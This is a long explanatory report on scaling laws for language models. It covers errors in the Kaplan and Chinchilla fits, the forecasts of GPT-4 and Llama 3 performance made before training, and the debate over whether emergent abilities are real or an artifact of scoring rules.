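| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting figures are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for their use of a single batch size. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the corrected figure, at 0.72.

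The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 team did not count this layer's compute. Leaving it out understates total compute by about 10% for the larger models in the replication and about 90% for the smallest. The error changed the slope of the fitted line because it was concentrated in the small models, at one end of the graph. An error of the same percentage for every model would have shifted the line without changing its slope.

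The warmup skewed the result further. It lasted 3,000 adjustments, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model, and many of the small models should ideally have finished training by then. They needed extra text to get through the warmup before they could do well. Once models were large enough to avoid this problem, the best amount of text grew only slowly with compute, so nearly all the extra compute seemed to belong in a larger model.

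Batch size caused a similar problem. Each adjustment used about half a million tokens, so a small model trained on its ideal amount of text received only a few hundred adjustments. When the researchers chose the batch size, learning rate and another optimizer setting to suit each model size, the exponent fell to about 0.5. These changes lowered the loss considerably for small models but only slightly for large ones.

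The runs behind this result used a constant learning rate after warmup. Decaying the learning rate lowered the loss substantially, but it helped large runs as well as small ones, so it had little effect on which model size was best.

*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) describes work by Pearce and Song, who traced part of the discrepancy to the 2020 team's parameter count, which left out embeddings. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model. A four-layer model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each represented by 128 numbers, has 6.4 million embedding parameters and about 0.8 million others. An eight-layer model with the same vocabulary and 512 numbers per token has about 25 million of each. The second model is 32 times the size of the first if embeddings don't count, but only 7 times if they do. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it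 does.

The two explanations overlap. A network can use the same table to read tokens at the start and score them at the end, and Porian and colleagues suggest that this sharing is why the 2020 team also left the last layer out of its compute count. In both explanations, the omitted quantities mattered most in the smallest models, and extrapolating the fitted line extended the error to models thousands of times larger.

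### An error in DeepMind's formula

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in DeepMind's analysis. With the published constants, DeepMind's fitted formula gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the paper's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The stated uncertainty was also far too small. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish.

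The team, from the research organization Epoch AI, had no access to DeepMind's data, so it took the data from a graph in DeepMind's paper. The graph was a vector image, which stores the exact position of each point. The team read the model sizes and compute from the positions and the losses, to within about 0.01 nats, from the colors. It recovered 240 usable runs out of more than 400.

Fitting the formula to these points produced different constants:

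L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too soon because DeepMind averaged the errors over its data points instead of adding them up. The software searches for the constants with the smallest total error and stops when further improvement looks negligible, and averaging made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The paper also rounded β to 0.28 from 0.2849, a value Epoch AI's researchers found in comments in the paper's source file. For a typical dataset, this rounding raises the predicted extra loss from limited text by about 13%.

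The refitted formula strengthens DeepMind's practical advice because it agrees with the company's other two methods. Its size exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and its best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla, the two sides of the balance condition, α × A/N^α and β × B/D^β, are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so the model is almost exactly the right size. With the published constants they are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean Chinchilla should have been smaller still.

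The refit also shrinks the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The refitted losses are 2.00 and 1.97, a gap of 0.026 nats, which is less than half of what the published formula gives. DeepMind's unrounded constants give 0.046. The benchmark scores did not change, so anyone who had used this pair of models to convert nats into MMLU points would have had to double the conversion rate after the refit. The 0.026 figure is itself uncertain, since the standard error of the floor alone is 0.03.

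The refitted formula predicts smaller returns from added compute than the 2020 compute law did. When a developer splits the budget optimally, the loss's distance from its floor shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.178, so halving that distance takes about 50 times the compute. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would remove a third of the remaining distance, but the total loss would fall only from 1.97 to 1.92 nats. That is a drop of less than 3%, whereas the 2020 formula predicts 11% for the same increase.

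Other developers' results broadly agree with Chinchilla's advice on model size and the amount of training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Anil and colleagues at Google, which found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They also cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, which found much the same but with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. A 2025 robustness check also supported the Chinchilla results.

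Other researchers had meanwhile used the faulty constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, the web version of the replication, lists a study of the carbon footprint of training, the design of a small open model named TeenyTinyLlama, and work by Sardana and colleagues on the combined cost of training and running a model. The cost of running models explains why developers soon stopped following Chinchilla's ratio. "Compute-optimal" refers only to training, but a small model is also cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one for much longer than the ratio recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

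### The 2026 "bug" dispute

The 2020 error became news in the summer of 2026, when Diogo Almeida published a blog post titled *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI at the time of the original study, wrote that the first scaling law was wrong because of a bug. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, he admitted that he had missed the problem himself and asked for a corrective note on the original paper.

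Chinese media coverage was more dramatic. 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, with a headline about OpenAI's downfall and a trillion's worth of computing power burned for nothing, accused the company of misleading the whole field. Its evidence included a claim that a French model reaches a given level of grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced this claim to a reader's comment under Almeida's post and noted that a peer-reviewed comparison from 2022 had found French less efficient than English.

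The replication by Porian and colleagues partly supports the word "bug". Leaving out the last layer's compute was a calculation mistake, and correcting it accounts for between two-fifths and half of the fall in the exponent, at least when it is corrected first. The rest came from the long warmup and the untuned optimizer, which are better described as weaknesses in the experiment. A single bug therefore doesn't explain the whole fall, though a corrective note would still be reasonable.

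新智元 blamed the learning-rate decay, arguing that it flattened the curves and made models look as if more text would teach them nothing. But the decay was too small to do this in the runs that determined the advice. In the replication, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens, and by that point a 131-billion-token schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. 新智元's argument was a cruder form of an explanation that DeepMind had proposed four years earlier and academics had refuted two years earlier.

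The charge of waste is partly right. According to the refitted formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute by training a model of about 47 billion parameters on about 890 billion tokens. With the published constants, the estimate is a quarter of the compute. Either way, the mistake in the planning formula was serious, because a very large training run used at least twice the compute it needed. But the extra compute was not entirely wasted, since loss fell with compute under both recipes. The correction changed how much a given amount of compute could reduce loss.

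OpenAI's result stood for about two years before a competitor, DeepMind, overturned it. Only a company with DeepMind's resources could easily have trained several hundred models and then committed a Gopher-sized run to testing the answer. Explaining OpenAI's error took much less compute, since Porian and colleagues needed no model larger than 901 million parameters, and finding DeepMind's own mistake took one graph and a source file. But this work depended on details that the companies had chosen to publish, such as the length of the warmup, the batch size and a plot of individual runs.

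## Predictions made before a large model was trained: GPT-4 and Llama 3

DeepMind expected Chinchilla to beat Gopher but published no figure for how much better it would perform. OpenAI in 2023 and Meta in 2024 did report numerical forecasts of their largest models' performance, based on much smaller models.

A forecast made before a large model is trained is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The forecaster has to choose a formula and decide which training runs to leave out without knowing the large model's result, so a bad choice leads to an inaccurate forecast.

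Formulas that fit small models equally well can also give very different predictions for large ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows this with Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The researchers fitted formulas to five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared the predictions with results from larger models. A plain power law, with no floor, predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 nats too low. That error is almost 20 times the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla under the refitted formula. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6% for one version of the training text and to 10% for another.

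The Pythia comparison was a back-test: the large models already existed, and the researchers left them out of the fit. Back-testing is better than fitting every point, but a researcher who dislikes the result can still change the formula. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for analyzing particle collisions, fitted a scaling law to small models before training others with more than a hundred times the compute. The predicted losses were within 1% of the real ones.

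### GPT-4's final loss

OpenAI released the large language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, one of the model's loss and one of its success at writing short programs.

Researchers can train a small model many times with different settings and keep the best version, but doing that with a model as large as GPT-4 is too expensive. OpenAI therefore developed training methods meant to behave predictably at every size, and checked them by predicting GPT-4's final loss. A loss well above the prediction would have suggested that something had gone wrong in training.

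The formula for loss was

L(C) = aC^b + c

Henighan and colleagues had used this form in 2020, with c as the irreducible loss and b as a negative exponent. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of its compute.

A forecast over such a distance depends heavily on the floor. If the loss above the floor shrinks as fast as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, 10,000 times the compute removes about four-fifths of it, and most of the remaining loss is the floor itself. Researchers can't measure the floor directly, so they infer it from the slight bend in the curve for small models. An error of 0.1 nats in the floor would shift the forecast by almost as much.

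OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. This ensured that GPT-4 had not memorized the test and gave the company a large body of text to measure on, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. Code is more regular than most prose, so an accurate forecast for code does not guarantee an equally accurate one for web pages, although Kaplan and colleagues had found that losses on different kinds of text tend to fall together.

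OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It reports that the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". Its graph shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but it gives no figure for the error. If the account is right, this is very strong evidence for the link between compute and loss, because the formula held over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and the prediction could easily have been wrong.

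### GPT-4's success at programming problems

HumanEval is a public benchmark of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model writes a Python function from a description, and a computer runs the function to check whether it works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed.

OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed another power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

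The average runs over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose k is 0.1 and a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, which makes the left-hand side 2.30. Multiplying the compute by 1,000 halves the left-hand side to 1.15, which corresponds to a pass rate of 32%. Two more thousandfold increases raise the rate to 56% and then 75%. A model with a thousandth of the original compute would solve the problem only 1% of the time. As compute grows, the pass rate therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

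The average of the logarithms differs from the score people usually quote. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an ordinary score of 50%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%, because problems the model rarely solves pull this average down sharply. OpenAI's formula does not predict GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67.0%, up from 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5.

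Problems that a small model never solves cause trouble for this method because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI restricted the analysis to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the benchmark, and divided the rest into six buckets of difficulty based on smaller models' performance. It then extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The company says it registered these predictions before training finished, using only information available before training started.

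The published graph shows the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The company deserves credit for mentioning the miss, but it didn't give the size of the error, so readers can't tell how serious it was.

Leaving out the hardest problems limits the result more than showing only one bucket does. If a larger model gains an ability that smaller ones lack, the gain should appear on problems that small models never solve. The HumanEval forecast shows that OpenAI could predict how much more often GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models sometimes solved, but it couldn't have shown in advance that a new kind of problem would become solvable. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict,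 such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning test on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend.

Outside researchers have had less success predicting across large gaps in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, back-tested a similar formula on school mathematics problems and needed models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute to predict accurately. OpenAI extrapolated across about a thousandfold gap, and it may have helped that they excluded the problems for which small models gave no usable data.

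The HumanEval forecast goes directly from compute to benchmark scores, the second link, so it supports the first two links taken together. Its formula does not include loss, so we can't use it to work out how much loss must fall to produce a given rise in the pass rate.

### What OpenAI withheld, and what it promised

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, number of parameters, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. It also gave no values for the constants in either formula, did not say which HumanEval problems were in each bucket, and showed no results for five of the six buckets. The horizontal axis of both graphs shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

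That last omission hides only the constant a in the loss formula. Dividing every compute figure by the same unknown number changes a but not the exponent b or the floor c. A careful reader could estimate b and c from the points on the graph, much as Epoch AI's researchers recovered DeepMind's data from a picture. But without absolute compute, the reader can't calculate what loss a given number of operations will produce, or compare OpenAI's curve with another company's.

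The graph also doesn't show what OpenAI expected before it saw the result. The dotted line is based only on the smaller models, but readers can't tell whether it was the only prediction OpenAI considered. OpenAI does not say how many forecasts it made or where it registered the ones for HumanEval.

OpenAI planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped that others in the field would do the same. Its reason was safety, since a company that knows in advance roughly what a model will be able to do has more time to decide how to train it and whether to release it.

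This goal is more demanding than what OpenAI did for GPT-4. OpenAI made its loss forecast after training had started, and its forecast of capabilities covered a single benchmark. For outsiders to hold a company to such a plan, the company would have to publish a dated prediction before training, naming the test, the scoring method and the expected range, and later publish the result. The system cards that companies release with new models, which describe the models' abilities and risks, don't serve this purpose if they only list scores, because readers can't tell from a score alone what the company expected.

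A company could record its forecast before training and still keep it secret from competitors by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast file. The hash would reveal only that a forecast existed. When the company released the model, it would publish the file, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the forecast.

### Llama 3's forecast in two steps

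Meta disclosed much more about Llama 3 than OpenAI did about GPT-4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the flagship model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone can download the model and measure its scores.

To choose the model's size, Meta repeated DeepMind's equal-compute experiment. It trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations, and found the best model at each budget. From these it fitted a formula for the best number of training tokens:

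tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta extrapolated this fit to its full budget and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it went on to use. However, the two published constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of roughly 600 billion parameters. Rounding explains much of the gap but not all of it, since even the most favorable unrounded values give only 14.3 trillion. The extrapolation is so long that raising the exponent from 0.53 to 0.54 would increase the token count by 80%. Meta also found that the curves of loss against model size grow flatter around their minimum as the compute budget increases, so a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best one would have performed about as well.

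Meta also wanted to forecast benchmark scores, which it did in two steps.

The first step predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For each question, the researchers calculated the normalized negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. They then fitted a straight line relating this answer loss to training compute, using only the small models from the size experiment. Other tokens don't dilute answer loss because it covers only the answers.

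The second step converts answer loss into accuracy, using a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which describes the two-step method as the traditional approach, writes the curve as

accuracy ≈ a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which climbs from 0 to 1. When a model's loss L is very high, accuracy is close to c, roughly what guessing would achieve. As loss falls, accuracy rises toward a + c, and it is halfway there when L equals l₀. The constant b is negative and determines how steep the rise is.

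The conversion can't be exact, because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3. If the three wrong answers get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the model chooses correctly. If one of them gets 0.4, the model chooses wrongly, though its loss on the correct answer is the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the main reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A sigmoid works only if such cases average out in much the same way in large and small models.

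Meta says its forecast extrapolates over four orders of magnitude. That is roughly true of the first step, where the flagship used 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model. The gap was much smaller in the second step, the conversion to accuracy, because Meta also fitted that curve to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. Meta assumed that the same curve would hold for the Llama 2 models, although they were trained on different text and used a different tokenizer.

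Meta reports the result for ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. It found the forecast "quite accurate", and the flagship Llama 3 model scored slightly higher than predicted. The text does not give the size of the error or the constants of the fit.

Accuracy on this benchmark was fairly easy to predict. After post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 94.8% and the flagship 96.9%. A sigmoid is nearly flat this close to the top, so an error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy. If accuracy runs from 25% to 100% and b is −10 per nat, an error of 0.05 nats shifts the forecast by 9 points in the middle of the curve but by less than 2 points where accuracy is about 96%. A benchmark on which Meta expected a score of around 60% would have been a much tougher test. In an outside test that followed a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training,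 *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found that a sigmoid typically missed ARC Challenge accuracy by 7 points.

Another weakness is that Meta doesn't say when it made the ARC forecast, which readers saw only alongside the outcome. Meta does explain that its method allows a forecast before pretraining starts, and it trusted the approach enough to choose its mix of training text with a similar method.

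Unlike OpenAI's HumanEval formula, Meta's method treats the first two links separately. It predicts loss from compute, then a benchmark score from loss. Meta measures this loss on the benchmark's own answers, so a successful forecast does not show that average loss on ordinary text would have predicted the score as well.

### From compute straight to accuracy

Researchers at Apple have argued that the intermediate step makes forecasts worse. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed to predict a benchmark score Q directly from compute:

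−log Q = A / C^α

This is essentially OpenAI's HumanEval formula, so it produces the same S-shaped rise. It differs only in taking the logarithm of the whole score instead of averaging logarithms across problems. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled scores so that the score expected from guessing became 0 and a perfect score became 1. On a test with four options, a score of 62.5% becomes 0.5.

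The study covered 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and twelve benchmarks in science, general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The researchers fitted the formula to runs that used at most 6 × 10^21 operations, leaving out those that scored less than 5 points above chance, and then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and was 1.7 on HumanEval.

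They then compared four ways of making the forecast:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.5 |
| Direct, power law with one bend | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 |
| Two steps, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, in which a small error in the predicted loss grows when a steep curve converts loss into accuracy. On ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta had used, the two-step sigmoid fit the existing runs better than the bent power law but predicted the larger runs less accurately, so choosing a method by fit alone would have meant choosing the worse predictor.

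Within this family of models, loss and accuracy were closely related. A sigmoid fitted from loss to accuracy typically explained more than 95% of the variation in scores, so the loss measures were not the source of the problem. This is more direct evidence for the second link than the GPT-4 or Llama 3 forecast, because it covers many runs and includes a general evaluation loss as well as loss on the answers.

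However, it holds for one training recipe. When the team trained models on C4, a collection of general web pages, scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but scores on programming and mathematics stayed near chance. Added compute improved the skills that the training text covered. The researchers also note that forecasts become reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that later training can change a model's scores in ways that a pretraining formula doesn't capture.

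Apple's study was a back-test, and it extrapolated over a much shorter range than OpenAI's thousandfold forecast. That makes it less impressive, and it provides little evidence about whether the direct formula would hold over a comparable range. But it is much easier to check, because Apple released the losses and benchmark results from all the runs. Anyone who suspects that the team chose its formula or cutoff to suit the data can try others.

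*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) extends the design from the end of training to the whole of it. The paper describes how losses, evaluation scores and the overall size of a model's parameters change at any point in training and at any scale, by combining ordinary scaling laws with the mathematics of optimization and a rescaling that makes the curves of different models coincide. One listed author, Mike Lewis, shares his name with a contributor to the Llama 3 paper, but that is not enough to count the work as a Meta study.

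Bu and colleagues report that the framework works for both text-only models and models that handle other media, and across different network designs and training settings. Describing the whole path would help with forecasting, because a developer could compare a large run with its predicted curve every day instead of waiting months for the final loss. These comparisons would also test the prediction many more times. The paper's main claim, though, is that its formulas describe training accurately, which is different from publishing a large model's curve before training it. Its evidence concerns the first link and, insofar as the evaluation scores come from benchmarks, the second.

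## Benchmarks run across model sizes

The published forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 each covered scores on a single benchmark. Developers have also tested more broadly how loss relates to benchmark scores, by training a family of models that differ mainly in size and giving them all the same tasks. Because the training text and method stay nearly the same, the larger models' lower loss can be attributed to their size, and the task scores separately measure how much better the models perform as loss falls.

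### GPT-3's eight sizes

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens each. They range from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The models' loss followed the power law published in January 2020 over a further hundredfold range of compute, with only small deviations.

The researchers then wrote that one might worry the fall in loss came only from "modeling spurious details of our training corpus". For example, a model that learned how particular websites format their dates would predict those websites better without being more useful. If the improvement came only from such details, scores on unrelated tasks would stay flat as the models grew.

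"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results for eight models on more than two dozen public datasets and some tests created for the paper. The models were not trained on these tasks. In the main setting, called few-shot prompting, each model saw solved examples (typically 10 to 100) followed by a new question, and then continued the text.

Some scores rose smoothly. TriviaQA is a quiz that the models had to answer from memory:

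| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA score, % | 7.0 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

On average, the score rose by about 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, though more slowly between the last two models.

Arithmetic scores rose much less evenly with model size. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit problems. It probably hadn't memorized the answers, since the team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the test and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

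Scores on other tasks hardly improved with model size. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and guessing would give 50%. No model in the family could reverse the letters of a word. The researchers plausibly attributed this second failure to tokenization, since a token often covers most of a word and the model doesn't receive the letters individually.

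The results show that lower loss reflected more than quirks of the training text. They also make it hard to say how much benchmark scores rise with a given fall in loss. Between the two largest models, the same fall in loss came with a gain of more than 70 points on three-digit addition, 14 on TriviaQA and essentially none on Word in Context.

One experiment used human judges instead of an answer key. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read short news articles and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, barely better than guessing. Larger models' articles were harder to tell from human writing, but they could still contain factual errors.

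### Gopher's results by subject

A year and a half later, DeepMind ran a larger comparison of the same kind. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, each for 300 billion tokens on the same mix of text. They compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks.

Gopher improved on the best smaller model by more than 25% on 79 tasks and by less than that on 57. It did the same or worse on the remaining 16. These are relative gains, so a rise from 16% to 20% counts as much as one from 40% to 50%. Twenty of the tasks measured how well the models predicted text, which is loss in a different unit, so only the other 132 provide evidence about the second link.

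Gopher did far better than smaller models at reading comprehension. On four-choice questions from high-school English exams, it scored 71.6%, while models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27%, 26% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores in medicine, science and the humanities also rose substantially. In a fact-checking test, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those that the evidence could not settle. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models had more factual knowledge but no deeper understanding of misinformation.

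Scores in mathematics and logic improved much less, and on a few tasks, such as high-school mathematics, Gopher scored below a smaller model. Scores on common-sense questions also improved little, but largely because the smaller models already did well on them. The researchers thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

Later models do better in these weak areas. For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for several thousand openly released models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models would exceed. At 10^24 operations, about twice what Gopher used, that score was 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

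Later research supports DeepMind's doubt about scale alone, although Gopher's scores are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues found that the ceiling on mathematics scores kept rising among models with the same pretraining compute, so something other than pretraining compute was also improving results. Models with only pretraining scored far below the ceiling in mathematics but close to it on a mostly knowledge-based test. Much of the progress in mathematics therefore seems to have come from later training and better methods.

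### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Both families raise the question of whether a developer could have predicted the large gains. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that a developer could not, at least for particular abilities. It said that loss falls predictably with scale and average performance across many tasks tends to improve, but that a specific ability can appear abruptly and without warning. Most of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, and several had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws.

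They compared this with the weather. The average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day, because individual days vary much more. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

GPT-3-type models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time and the full GPT-3 80% of the time. When Google roughly doubled the size of a model, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its computer programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought very small gains.

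Besides their warning, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, a point Bowman later made with his "mystery box". To illustrate this, they used language models of different sizes as recommendation systems, with almost no task-specific data, and found that larger models made better recommendations. They chose this application for its economic relevance, but measured the quality of the recommendations, not what anyone would pay for them.

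The argument works for an investor who can profit from whatever abilities appear. It is less useful to a firm that needs a model for one particular job, such as processing insurance claims, because average performance is a poor guide to performance on that job. The paper's results also imply that safety is harder to guarantee, because a harmful ability could appear as suddenly as addition did.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

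Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), from Google, Stanford, the University of North Carolina and DeepMind, gathered dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some amount of compute and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

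Word in Context is a good example because its flat results had already misled people. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance with up to about 5 × 10^23 operations of training. The GPT-3 team had suggested that the cause might be the network's design, which processes text in only one direction, or the way it was trained to predict text. But Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance without any such redesign after 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about five times as many.

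The scale at which models begin to beat chance on a task varies between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models began to score above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, though both are more than twice its size. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might be one reason.

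In 2023 a Stanford team led by Rylan Schaeffer replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule and not from the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the rule, known as exact match, gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each token | Exact match on ten tokens |
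|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a benchmark gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are correct, and errors on each token are independent. A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95% then goes from a score of 11% to 60%. Below 50% per-token accuracy, the score stays near zero even if the model is improving. If the benchmark gave partial credit, the same progress would look gradual.

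The same arithmetic applies to GPT-3's three-digit addition. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy therefore rises much less abruptly than the raw scores, though still steeply. The calculation is rough, because a missed carry can spoil several digits at once and many of the sums have four digits.

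OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained none between 7.1 and 280 billion. The results therefore can't show whether benchmark scores rose suddenly or steadily across these 13-fold and 39-fold increases in size.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about scoring. For six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they measured loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. This supports the Stanford argument. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where a model only picks an option, so no long answer can be marked wrong because of its last token. Partial credit also doesn't explain why models start to get the intermediate steps of a calculation right.

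The multiple-choice cases are a fair but not decisive answer, because choosing an option also involves a cutoff. A slight rise in the right option's probability can lift it above the most probable wrong one. But the average score would jump sharply only if this happened on many questions at about the same scale. Lourie and colleagues similarly say that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but that other tasks remain "stubbornly emergent", a phrase from Zhao and colleagues. The dispute was still open in 2025, when the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* included a section titled "Do emergent abilities really exist?"

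The Stanford argument helps with forecasting only if someone knows how to use the smoother measure. Wei and colleagues noted that they could not use the falling loss on their six tasks to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply. The harsh scoring rule is also sometimes the right one. A customer who asks for a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the model's underlying progress was smooth.

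### Outside tests of loss against scores

Wei and colleagues went looking for sudden jumps, so their examples do not show how common jumps are. Lourie, Hu and Cho took all 46 tasks from a study in which Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text, and sorted the tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. Scores on the other 28 jumped, fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose and then fell.

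The standard is strict. It classes S-shaped curves as unpredictable because they are hard to extend, although Meta successfully extended one for Llama 3. Results for small models may also look flat because the models are too similar. In one set of runs that Lourie and colleagues examined, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend, but a trend appeared in another set that covered a wider range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes these experiments and could differ in others. Still, it does mean that a developer can't assume a clean trend on a new task without checking.

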